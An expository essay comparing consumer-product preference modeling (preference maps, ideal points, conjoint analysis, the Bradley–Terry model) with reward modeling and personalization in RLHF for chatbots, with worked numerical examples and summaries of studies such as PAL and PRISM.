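# Limits of the consumer-product analogy for preferences over language model outputs

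## How preferences are modeled for products and for AI answers

The consumer-product analogy compares how companies predict the appeal of a product with how AI developers predict the appeal of a machine-written answer. Food companies and market researchers have long estimated how much people will like a yogurt or a potato crisp from attributes such as sweetness, crunch and price. Similarly, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect people's choices between answers, fit a model that predicts those choices, and train the chatbot to write answers that the model scores highly. Because the two procedures share much of their mathematics, some researchers treat preferences over answers as a form of consumer choice and borrow the tools that economists and marketers built to study it.

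How far that borrowing is justified depends on the details of both procedures. The product side is older and easier to picture.

### Panels, ratings and preference maps

A company deciding which crisp to sell needs two kinds of data, which it gets from different people. One kind comes from a descriptive panel, a small group of trained assessors who score every crisp on agreed sensory attributes such as saltiness or greasiness. They learn to measure each attribute the same way every time, and they never say which crisp they like. The panel in *Exploring Sensory Attributes in Spinach- and Offals-Filled Chicken Roulades* scored 40 attributes this way.

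Ordinary consumers taste the same crisps and give each one a hedonic rating of how much they like it, often on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". They are untrained because the company wants the reaction of people like its customers. Heymann (2019), in *A personal history of sensory science*, traces this kind of testing to David Peryam's work at the army Quartermaster's store in Chicago. The division of labor between trained judges and consumers is at least as old as a 1953 survey of the field by the statistician Ralph Bradley. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, recommended three to ten well-trained judges for detecting differences between samples, and a large untrained panel, representative of the market, for measuring consumer preference.

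A preference map is the statistical model that joins the two tables. Forty attributes are too many axes for a handful of products, so the analyst first compresses them with principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of attributes along which the products differ most. In *Consumer Preference of Traditional Korean Soy Sauce (Ganjang)*, which maps 36 soy sauces, the first combination ran from sweet and umami to bitter and astringent. The first two combinations accounted for 51.3% of the variation in the sensory profiles, so keeping only those two discards nearly half of that variation before the liking data are used.

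Each product now has coordinates on the map, and the analyst regresses liking on them, separately for each consumer or for each group of consumers with similar tastes. Sensory scientists call this external preference mapping. Internal preference mapping builds the map from the liking data alone and uses the attributes afterwards to interpret it. *The Hedonext® Method* includes an internal map of eight olive oils, drawn from nine-point ratings.

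The general form of the regression is a quadratic surface. Write $y$ for a person's overall liking of a product and $x_i$ for the product's coordinate on dimension $i$:

$$y = a_0 + \sum_i a_i x_i + \sum_i b_i x_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

The constant sets the overall level of liking, the linear terms tilt the surface, and the squared terms curve it. The cross-product terms let the effect of one dimension depend on another. For example, people might like salt in a crunchy crisp but dislike it in a greasy one. In 1972, the psychometrician J. Douglas Carroll arranged the simpler special cases of this formula into a hierarchy, and the *Preference Mapping in Excel tutorial* from XLSTAT, a maker of statistical software, still covers them.

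When every $b$ and every $c$ is zero, only the linear part remains. This is the vector model, in which more of an attribute is always better or always worse, so liking rises without limit in one direction across the map. *Subjective (dis)utility of effort*, which fits the same models to people's preferences among mental and physical tasks, notes the odd consequence that the favorite of a person described by this model lies outside the set of items on offer.

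Now keep the squared terms but give them all the same coefficient $b$, still with no cross-products. On a two-dimensional map, completing the square turns the formula into

$$y = k + b\left[(x_1-p_1)^2 + (x_2-p_2)^2\right], \qquad p_i = -\frac{a_i}{2b}$$

where $k$ is a constant. Liking now depends only on a product's distance from the point $(p_1, p_2)$. If $b$ is negative, that point is the ideal point, the combination of attribute levels the person likes best, with liking falling off on every side. If $b$ is positive, it is an anti-ideal point, the worst spot on the map. Take some invented numbers: $y = 5 + 0.8x_1 + 0.4x_2 - 0.2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. The ideal point sits at (2, 1), where predicted liking is 6.0. A product one unit away in any direction gets 5.8, and a product two units away gets 5.2. If $b$ differs between the dimensions, the circles of equal liking stretch into ellipses, and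 if the two values have opposite signs the surface becomes a saddle with no best point at all. The vector model is the limiting case in which the ideal point lies so far off the map that the circles look like straight lines.

*Liking Product Landscape* reports that practitioners seldom use the elliptical and full quadratic versions. On a two-dimensional map, the full quadratic version has six coefficients, compared with three for the vector model, and six is a lot to estimate from ten products.

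XLSTAT's worked example combines 99 consumers' ratings of ten commercial crisps with eight experts' scores on eleven attributes, though the expert scores were simulated for teaching. The consumers were sorted into nine groups. The vector model fitted best for seven groups, one group had an anti-ideal point near the middle of the map, and only four of the nine fits were statistically significant. The map is still usable. Five groups disliked an earthy crisp that was neither sweet nor salty, most groups put another crisp first, and the tutorial recommends the result to marketing and development teams. In one technique from *Validation of Optimization Methods for Sensory Characteristics Using Rate-All-That-Apply and Intensity Scales*, a study of apple juice, the analyst overlays the regions of the map that each consumer likes better than average, takes the point where the most regions overlap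 as the ideal product, and works back from that point to the sensory profile that developers should aim for.

### Conjoint analysis

Market researchers often want to predict the appeal of products that don't exist yet. In conjoint analysis, they describe possible products as bundles of attribute levels and ask people to rate the bundles or choose between them. From the responses, they estimate each level's part-worth, which is its contribution to the product's overall appeal. In the simplest version, a product's overall appeal is the sum of its part-worths. Here is an invented set of part-worths for a pot of yogurt, with the less attractive level of each attribute fixed at zero.

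| Attribute | Level | Part-worth |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit content | 10% | 0 |
| Fruit content | 20% | 0.9 |
| Price | $1.50 | 0 |
| Price | $1.00 | 0.7 |
| Pot | plastic | 0 |
| Pot | glass | 0.3 |

A fruity yogurt in glass at $1.50 scores 0.9 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.2, and a plainer one in plastic at $1.00 scores 0.7. The researcher can also use the table to estimate what an attribute is worth in money. Fifty cents off adds 0.7 to the score and the extra fruit adds 0.9, so the fruit is worth about 64 cents to this buyer, assuming each cent off adds the same amount. The researcher can score any of the eight possible yogurts this way, including combinations that no respondent saw.

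### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The AI procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, divide it into three stages. Developers first train a language model on good example answers. They then use human comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts people's preference. Finally, they train the language model to earn high scores while staying close to the model from the first stage.

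For each comparison, a person reads a prompt (the request put to the chatbot) and two answers, then picks the better answer. These people are often paid workers, and they generally have detailed instructions on which styles or values to prioritize (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*). Some interfaces also have them rate how much better the chosen answer is. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-step scale with no option for a tie, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. He adds that in practice almost everyone trains only on which answer was chosen.

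The reward model is usually a language model itself, with an added output layer that returns a single number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the number it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two such scores into the probability that a person chooses the first answer over the second:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

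If the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 0.8, the gap is 1.2 and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1.2}) \approx 0.77$, so about 77 people in 100 should pick the first. Equal scores give one half. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the gap. A reward of 2.0 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another answer's reward, unlike a rating of 7 on the nine-point scale, which by itself means that someone liked the crisp.

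Fitting works backwards from the choices to the scores. With $N$ comparisons, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ in each, developers look for the model parameters that minimize the loss, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives in its standard form:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x^{(n)},y_w^{(n)}) - r(x^{(n)},y_l^{(n)})\big)$$

In the example, a person who picks the first answer adds $-\ln 0.77 \approx 0.26$ to the sum, and a person who picks the second adds 1.46. Reducing this sum means raising the scores of chosen answers and lowering the scores of rejected ones, with the largest corrections where the prediction was furthest off. Lambert and his coauthors cite papers from 2020 to 2022 in which reward models agreed with people roughly 60 to 75% of the time.

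The last stage concerns the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. Writing $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model as it stood before this stage, Raheja and Pochhi give the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The solution is each answer's original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

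If the original model was equally likely to write either of the two answers above, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy writes the first one 3.3 times as often as the second, matching the 77-to-23 split in people's predicted choices. Halving $\beta$ raises the ratio to 11 to 1. Developers can therefore use $\beta$ to choose how hard to push toward a high score. Pushing too hard causes overoptimization, in which the predicted score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula.

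### A shared ancestry

The Bradley-Terry model, the formula at the center of RLHF, was used early on in taste tests. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recalls that his interest in the subject arose from sensory difference testing. His 1952 paper with Milton Terry included a small example in which two tasters judged pork roasts from hogs on different diets.

His survey also works through a larger taste test, with four versions of one product and 372 comparisons. He gives each version a positive "worth" $w$ instead of a score, and the probability of choosing the first of two versions is $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$. The best version had a fitted worth of 0.5193 and the worst 0.1082, so the predicted probability that a taster prefers the best to the worst is 83%. Tasters did so in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. This is the same model as the reward-model formula, with the natural logarithm of each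 worth as the score. The two scores here differ by 1.57, and the reward-model formula converts that gap to the same 83%.

Two of the four versions were never compared with each other, but the model still predicts how preferences between them would split (about 62 to 38) from their results against the other two. A reward model must also score answers that appeared in no comparison, which it can do only from their text. In that respect it is closer to conjoint analysis, which uses attribute levels to score a yogurt that nobody has seen.

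The idea behind the formula predates Bradley and Terry. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each item produces a sensation that varies from one occasion to the next, and that someone comparing two items reports which sensation was stronger. Heymann reports that Thurstone also took part in some of the earliest consumer testing. Economists call the general version the random utility model: an item's value to the chooser is a fixed score plus random noise, and the chooser takes the item with the higher total. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's model. If it follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the difference between two noise terms is logistic and the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025), which applies this framework to RLHF, credits the general model to the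 economist Daniel McFadden, the normal version to Thurstone and the Gumbel version to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Bradley reports that the two versions give very similar results in applications.

Using the Bradley–Terry model for both products and AI answers does not by itself show that the two kinds of preference are alike. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the same model in 1929 for rating chess players, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects various other derivations, some from stylized games.

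Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace the ideas behind preference modeling in AI back to the advice in the *Port-Royal Logic* (1662) to weigh a good or an evil by its probability. Their history continues through Jeremy Bentham's hedonic calculus, Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1931), and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which states the conditions under which a single utility function can represent a person's preferences. RLHF takes its pairwise comparisons from Bradley and Terry and its optimization methods from control engineering. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick examine the assumptions that RLHF inherited from these sources. One is that "any and all preferences and goals can be quantified and measured", which a sensory scientist would find familiar. Another is that a higher reward means better behavior, which comes from problems such as minimizing a machine's energy use,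 where engineers could specify what counted as success.

### The analogy as an argument

Some researchers use the analogy between products and AI answers to improve training methods, and others use it to explain those methods to economists. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) uses choice models from economics, marketing and operations research, developed for people picking from an assortment, to train on rankings of several answers as well as on pairs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) treats both the example answers and the comparison labels as human choices, and uses discrete choice theory to provide foundations for several training methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes fitting a reward model as estimating a choice model whose alternatives are pieces of text.

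Critics of current methods use the same vocabulary. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. A model that gives each item a single score cannot reproduce this cycle. The example is meant to support richer models for AI answers, but it applies equally to models of product choice. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) frames RLHF as a choice model in order to argue that preferences over text violate one of the standard assumptions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options stay the same regardless of which other options are available.

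What these uses have in common is the thought that an answer is enough like a product for the same kind of model to apply. Reconstructed as an argument, which is tidier than anything in the works just named, it has three premises:

1. The items have attributes that are known and measurable.
2. What people like is the thing to predict.
3. The fitted model guides a choice among items that people will try again.

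It concludes from these that anyone modeling preferences over AI answers should proceed as a food company does. They should describe the answers by their attributes, estimate how people's liking or choices depend on those attributes, and favor the answers with the highest predicted appeal.

Under the first premise, the axes of the map are attributes that can be scored. A panel can score a crisp's saltiness, and someone could presumably score an answer's length, tone and format. *From Weights to Words* (2026) contains the closest AI counterpart to a table of part-worths. It models the utility of each possible response as a weighted sum of the response's features, which are supplied by a language model instead of a panel.

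The second premise also sets the standard of success. If a consumer sincerely reports liking a crisp, no other fact about the crisp could show the report to be wrong, so a model that predicts the report has fully succeeded. Lambert similarly describes preference data as what developers use when there is no right answer, and his example is a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish.

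The third premise is that a chatbot developer misled by preference data gets corrected when users come back with their next question or stop coming, much as the crisp company would be corrected by its repeat sales. The crisp company picks one recipe out of ten and sells it to people who eat the crisps and then decide whether to buy another bag. If a preference map misled the company, weak repeat sales would show it. Chatbot developers also choose between versions based on people's comparisons, and businesses now pay for tests of this kind. Arena, which grew out of a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

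## Best amounts and taste groups carry over to AI answers

Product researchers have found that people often like a middle amount of an attribute best, but disagree about which amount that is. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the psychophysicist Howard Moskowitz's work on sugars, perfumes and foods. Both findings apply to AI answers with little change.

### Peaks and taste groups in products

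*The Sweetness and Pleasantness of Sugars* (Moskowitz, 1971) reports nine experiments on 43 sugars. For most of them, perceived sweetness $S$ follows a power function of concentration $C$, $S = kC^n$. Sweetness therefore keeps increasing as sugar is added, while liking typically rises, peaks and then falls. When Moskowitz and colleagues added sugar at five concentrations to a vanilla pudding, a yellow cake, a cherry drink and plain water, liking peaked at about the same perceived sweetness in all four, although the amount of sugar at the peak differed.

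A peak in the average can hide very different people. Moskowitz (1986), in *Sensory segmentation of fragrance preferences*, drew two imaginary panelists, one who likes a perfume less as some note gets stronger and one who likes it more. A panel made up of such people can still produce a smooth hump when the analyst averages their ratings. To look for groups behind the average, he had women rate 15 fragrances without knowing the brands, both for liking and for attributes such as sweetness and spiciness. He estimated the levels at which each woman's liking was highest and then grouped women whose best levels were similar. Three groups came out, which he named by how strong an impact they wanted from a perfume. These are some of their best levels, in the panel's own rating units:

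| Attribute | Whole panel | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 52 | 47 | 56 | 60 |
| Sweetness | 50 | 36 | 55 | 55 |
| Spiciness | 37 | 30 | 37 | 52 |

A perfume with the sweetness the panel as a whole liked best would be far too sweet for the low-impact group and slightly too dry for everyone else. Age and the perfumes the women already wore were only loosely related to group membership. A clustering procedure will divide almost any panel into groups, so these groups could be statistical artifacts. Moskowitz considered this possibility but argued that the groups were real because similar ones had appeared in studies of coffee and other products.

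The evidence at hand is weaker for his best-known case, spaghetti sauce. According to *How Sensory Research and Advertising Redefined the Pasta Sauce Market* (2022), a retelling by the consultancy IMS Legal, Campbell's hired him in the late 1980s to survey American consumers, and about a third of them preferred a chunky sauce. The company responded with Prego Thick and Chunky. Moskowitz had complained in the perfume paper that most researchers at private companies cannot publish their results, which may be why the sauce work is much easier to find in retellings than in a published paper.

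### Two groups and one recipe

A company that sells one recipe to two groups with different tastes may please both less than if it made a recipe for each. As a hypothetical example, suppose a person's liking for a sauce is $9 - 0.5(s-p)^2$, where $s$ is the sauce's sweetness and $p$ is that person's ideal sweetness. Half the customers have an ideal of 4 and half have an ideal of 8. A sauce at 6 is two units from both ideals, so everyone rates it $9 - 0.5 \times 4 = 7$. If the company instead sold sauces at 4 and 8, each group would rate its own sauce 9.

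Now average the two groups' liking curves:

$$\tfrac12\big[9-0.5(s-4)^2\big]+\tfrac12\big[9-0.5(s-8)^2\big] = 7-0.5(s-6)^2$$

The average is a curve with a single peak at 6. Nobody likes a sweetness of 6 best, but an analyst who saw only this curve might conclude that people do. The variance of the ideals is 4 here, and the two lost points equal 0.5 times that variance. This rule holds for any spread of ideals under this formula, so a single recipe loses few points when people's ideals are close together and many when they are far apart.

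Selling two sauces helps only if enough people get the right one. The right sauce scores 9, while the wrong one is four units from a person's ideal and scores 1. If a fraction $q$ of customers get the right sauce, the average is $9q + (1-q) = 1 + 8q$, which beats the compromise's 7 only when $q$ is above 0.75. Supermarket shoppers can find the sauce they prefer after a try or two, but a chatbot that writes one answer has to guess which kind the user would prefer.

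The same arithmetic applies to answer length. Suppose one unit is 50 words, and half the users like 200-word answers best while the other half like 400-word answers best. A 300-word answer scores 7 with everyone. A chatbot can score 9 by identifying a user's group correctly, but it scores 1 if it picks the wrong group.

### What a single score can represent

A reward model returns one number, which training pushes up, but that number can peak at a particular length instead of always rising with length as in the vector model. The Bradley–Terry formula leaves open how the score depends on the text. For example, if $L$ is length in units of 50 words, the reward $7 - 0.5(L-6)^2$ peaks at 300 words. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *PAL* that an ideal-point model with the usual logistic curve is a Bradley–Terry model whose score is based on distance. The score also depends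 on the prompt, so the peak can be at ten words for a question about Peru's capital and at 800 for a request to plan a two-week trip there.

A single score, however, cannot rank the same two answers in opposite orders. One group picks the 200-word answer over the 400-word answer, and the other does the reverse. If the reward model scores the short answer higher, it is wrong about the second group. If it scores them equally, it predicts that everyone has a 50% chance of picking either one. Giving the score two peaks, at 200 and 400 words with a dip at 300, doesn't help, because the model would then predict that everyone prefers 400 words to 300, whereas people who like 200-word answers prefer 300.

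To give both groups answers they like, the model needs information about the user. The prompt occasionally supplies it, as when someone asks for a one-line answer. Otherwise the developer has to add it by fitting a score for each person or group, much as a sensory scientist fits a preference map to each consumer or group. That requires records of who chose what. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, point out that most early datasets for RLHF have no stable user identifiers, so developers who train on them have little choice but to pool everyone's choices.

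### What pooled choices average to

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns in that case. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the model never receives as input. The rater's identity is one example, and others are the rater's instructions or the day of the week. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of comparisons in which answer $a$ beats answer $b$, pooled over everyone, and count an answer against itself as one half. The Borda count of $a$ among a set $A$ of possible answers is its average share of wins:

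$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and his coauthors prove that fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. The Borda count is a voting rule, so a developer who pools raters' comparisons is in effect ranking the answers by vote.

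Elections can go badly for the compromise. In the length example, suppose that the only answers on offer have 200, 300 and 400 words and that people always pick the one they like better. With two equal groups, every comparison splits 50–50, so the learned score is flat and the 300-word answer gets no credit for being acceptable to everyone. If 60% of users like short answers, the results are as follows:

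| Answer length | Average liking | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 5.8 | 0.57 |
| 300 words | 7.0 | 0.50 |
| 400 words | 4.2 | 0.43 |

The learned score now ranks the 200-word answer first, although 40% of users rate it 1 and the 300-word answer has a higher average rating. A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

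The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Their choices train the reward model to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant. The richer students gain slightly, and the poorer students lose information they need to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences can let a few people with extreme views decide the outcome.

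Even with pooling, the learned score ranks answers by their average utility if the differences between people behave like random noise, independent from answer to answer and equally spread for each. Taste groups break this condition. In the example, people agree about the 300-word answer but disagree sharply about the other two, so the differences are not equally spread.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons sometimes do not contain enough information to recover the average utility, so no method can always repair the damage using those comparisons alone. Ordinary regression on ratings does recover the average. A food company that collects nine-point ratings would therefore find the compromise at 7.0, provided its consumers use the scale in roughly the same way. A market researcher who pooled anonymous choices between yogurts would have the same trouble as the chatbot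 developer, because the food company's advantage comes from its ratings.

Developers can at least detect hidden differences in how raters judged answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. They used a public set of comparisons in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and honesty and others by harmlessness. For one version of the model, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. The drop was a clear sign of the hidden difference, even though the model had no record of which standard each rater had applied. However, these groups came from the raters' instructions, so the result is little evidence of whether people with the same instructions fall into taste groups.

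A distribution of scores also lets developers choose answers cautiously. They can rank answers by the low end of each distribution, which in the length example would favor 300 words, since nobody rates that answer below 7. The researchers tried this on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In another version of their model, the share of cases in which the harmful answer outscored the safe one fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. This is like finding a better compromise recipe. As Kirk and colleagues observe, such methods use no information about who the user is, so they cannot tailor answers to anyone.

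### Fitting ideal points to AI answers

PAL goes further and gives each user a separate score. In its first variant, PAL-A, a neural network $f$ places each answer, together with its prompt, at a point in a learned space. User $i$ has an ideal point $a^{(i)}$, which the network maps into the same space, and the predicted choice depends on which answer lands closer to it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid i) = h\big(\|f(y_2)-f(a^{(i)})\|^2 - \|f(y_1)-f(a^{(i)})\|^2\big)$$

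Here $h$ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic. This is the ideal-point model used in preference mapping, except that no panel has named or scored the axes.

Learning a separate ideal point for every user would take too many comparisons. Chen and colleagues therefore learn a small number $K$ of prototype ideal points $p_k$ from everyone's data and represent each user's ideal point as a weighted average of them, $a^{(i)} = \sum_k w^{(i)}_k p_k$, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For a new user, the model has to learn only $K$ weights. The second variant, PAL-B, keeps the blending but replaces the ideal point with a preferred direction, computed from the prompt and the user's weights. It scores an answer by how well the answer lines up with that direction.

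One test used summaries of Reddit posts, with training data from ten raters who each made at least 1,000 comparisons. The larger version of PAL-A predicted 61.3% of held-out choices with one prototype, which amounts to giving each summary a single score for everyone, and 90.0% with two. PAL-B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 92.8%. A standard model trained by direct preference optimization, with no information about the user, predicted 58.9%.

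The two taste groups in this test were artificial, however. An earlier team had relabeled the data so that most of the ten raters always preferred the longer summary and the rest always the shorter one. The experiment shows that a model with several scores can detect opposed groups that a single score has to blur together, but it cannot show that real readers divide this way. It also doesn't test for a best middle amount, because both groups follow the vector model, like Moskowitz's two imaginary panelists, and so have no such amount.

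PAL-A, which uses ideal points, also predicted new people's choices less accurately than PAL-B, which does not use them. Chen and colleagues gave 31 further raters artificial preferences of the same two kinds and fitted only their weights. After ten comparisons from each person, PAL-B predicted 91.6% of their remaining choices and PAL-A predicted 73.4%. Even with 100 comparisons, PAL-A reached only 74.4%.

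Chen and colleagues also used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's real choices between AI-generated images. On test images that did not overlap with PickScore's training data, PAL-B scored 70.0%, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, the previous best model. But PAL beat the previous best even with a single prototype, so the gain is not evidence of taste groups. The data also contained little disagreement to model, since different people who labeled the same pair of training images agreed 94% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this agreement to the strict criteria labelers were given, which they followed in place of their own tastes. When Chen and colleagues added artificial taste groups by tinting images red or blue, the single-score model scored 75.4% and PAL scored 95.2%.

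### Personal tuning with real users

Kirk and colleagues tested personal scores on the people whose tastes they were meant to capture. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbot answers for a dataset called PRISM, giving about 46 ratings each. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked with four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with eight billion parameters. The second was a copy tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third was a copy tuned on the same ratings plus a learned code for each person, which blends shared components much as PAL blends prototypes. The fourth received a written description of the user in its instructions.

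Each person held four sets of conversations, covering topics of their own choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They first saw one reply from each model and picked a favorite. People chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0% and the model with the written description 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points above the ordinary one on a 100-point scale and the pooled model 4.3 points above it, so pooled data produced about three quarters of the improvement. The direct gap between the two tuned models was 1.46 points, which was statistically significant but small, with no reliable difference in how often people ranked each first.

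Chen and colleagues had also compared this personal tuning method with PAL. On the artificial groups, it predicted 91% of choices, 32 percentage points more than its pooled counterpart. That gap can't be compared directly with the gap in users' ratings, because prediction accuracy and ratings are different measures. But it shows that the method can find opposed groups when they exist and each person supplies a thousand comparisons. With real people and far fewer ratings from each, it did little better than pooling.

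One explanation is that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. In the formula above, the gain from serving everyone their ideal is proportional to the variance of the ideals, so there is little to gain when the variance is small. Kirk and colleagues favor a version of this, in which shared preferences benefit most users, but they also suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personal. If people came back with the same topics and the same ways of asking, the model could have inferred a good deal about their tastes from the prompt. Thin data could produce the same result, since a personal code estimated from 46 ratings will sometimes misrepresent a person's taste. People are also inconsistent. In one set of conversations, the model someone rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69% of the time, so even perfect knowledge of a person's taste would not win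 every trial. The experiment therefore puts a limit only on what this method gained from these data, and the true differences in taste could be larger.

It provides even less evidence about best amounts. Each additional 100 characters in the opening reply raised the odds of being picked by 57%, which fits the vector model. But the models' opening replies averaged only 262 to 355 characters, or roughly two to four sentences. People would also prefer longer replies within that range if most of them had an ideal length above it. The individually tuned model kept a significant advantage over the ordinary one after the researchers adjusted for length, so length was not the only factor.

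Demographics predicted taste poorly, as they had for perfume. Models that received only a description of the user's age, gender, job and similar details averaged a rating of 52, compared with 59 for models that also received a summary of the user's past preferences and 65 for the individually tuned model. The models given written descriptions scored lower than the tuned model partly because their replies were shorter, and Kirk and colleagues expect such descriptions to work better in larger models.

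## What it means for a product's attributes to be fixed and measurable

The argument for treating answers like products starts from the premise that the items have known and measurable attributes. "Fixed and measurable" can mean at least four things, and many products lack some of them. This complicates the objection that an answer's clarity, unlike the sugar content of a soft drink, can't be read off a label.

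| Meaning | Soft drink | Conjoint study of phones |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges the same item | All tasters drink from one batch | All respondents read the same description |
| The list of attributes exists before the test | The company decides to study sugar and acidity | The researcher decides to study price and storage |
| The company knows each level without asking consumers | The recipe has 100 grams of sugar per liter | The description states $600 and 256 GB |
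| A designer can change one attribute and hold the rest | A second batch has 80 grams of sugar and is otherwise the same | A second phone costs the same but has 512 GB |

A perfume can be the same for everyone who smells it even though its maker has to ask people how spicy it is, as Moskowitz did.

### Products as bundles of characteristics

The classic economic statement of the premise is Lancaster's (1966) *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, which proposed that people have preferences over the characteristics of goods and want the goods only as a way to get them. LibreTexts' *Lancaster's (1966) Characteristics Model* illustrates the idea with fruit juices, which differ in their mix of sweetness, tartness, calories and nutrients.

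Write $x_j$ for the number of glasses of juice $j$ that a person drinks and $b_{ij}$ for the amount of characteristic $i$ in one glass. The person's total of each characteristic is

$$z_i = \sum_j b_{ij}\,x_j$$

and their utility depends on the $z$'s alone. Suppose a glass of orange juice has 6 units of sweetness and 5 of tartness, and a glass of grape juice has 10 and 1. Half a glass of each gives 8 and 3. If a company launches a new juice with 8 and 3, the theory predicts that people will value a glass of it exactly as much as the mixture, although nobody has tasted it. Conjoint analysis relies on the same idea when it predicts a new product's appeal from part-worths. Wierenga (1984), in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, links Lancaster's theory directly to the models with several attributes that consumer researchers had developed separately.

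Lancaster assumed that each good provides its characteristics in fixed proportions. Someone who drinks only orange juice can't get more tartness without more sweetness, though the manufacturer may be able to change the recipe. The theory also requires numerical values for the $b$'s, which are easy to supply for calories and harder for tartness.

### Telling the effects of attributes apart

Changing one attribute at a time matters because attributes often vary together in the market. Suppose every phone with 256 GB of storage costs $800 and every phone with 128 GB costs $600. People who prefer the $800 phone might want the storage despite the price, or they might take the high price as a sign of quality. Sales data can't separate the two explanations. *ConjointNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of engine capacity and fuel consumption, which are correlated in real cars.

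In a conjoint study, the researcher can also describe phones that no shop sells. Here are invented average ratings for all four combinations:

| | $600 | $800 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 GB | 6 | 5 |
| 256 GB | 8 | 7 |

The 256 GB phones average 7.5 and the 128 GB phones average 5.5, so the extra storage adds 2 points. Both averages include one cheap phone and one expensive phone, so the effect of price cancels out. By the same method, the higher price lowers the rating by 1 point. A researcher who had only the two phones from the shops would have seen ratings of 6 and 7, and could have wrongly concluded that people prefer higher prices.

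This design is orthogonal: each level of one attribute appears equally often with each level of the other. As Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, explains, orthogonal or nearly orthogonal designs let researchers estimate the effect of each attribute independently. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, however. Brauner's survey software allows six attributes with four levels each, which makes $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible products. Researchers therefore test a carefully chosen subset. With a third attribute, battery size, there are eight possible phones, but these four are enough to keep the attributes apart:

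| Storage | Price | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| 128 GB | $600 | large |
| 128 GB | $800 | small |
| 256 GB | $600 | small |
| 256 GB | $800 | large |

For any two attributes, each pair of levels appears exactly once. Testing fewer phones in this way assumes that the attributes' effects add up. Suppose people give the 256 GB phone at $800 an extra point because they like that combination. This raises the average score of the two large-battery phones by half a point, so the analyst would credit the battery with an effect even if nobody cared about batteries.

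Zhang and colleagues tested whether allowing for such interactions improves predictions. A neural network that can represent interactions correctly predicted 68.8% of people's choices between cars, compared with 61.8% for an additive model. But the network scored only slightly higher on a second measure, how reliably a model's scores separate the two possible outcomes (0.661, compared with 0.659). The car data are therefore weak evidence that interactions matter much.

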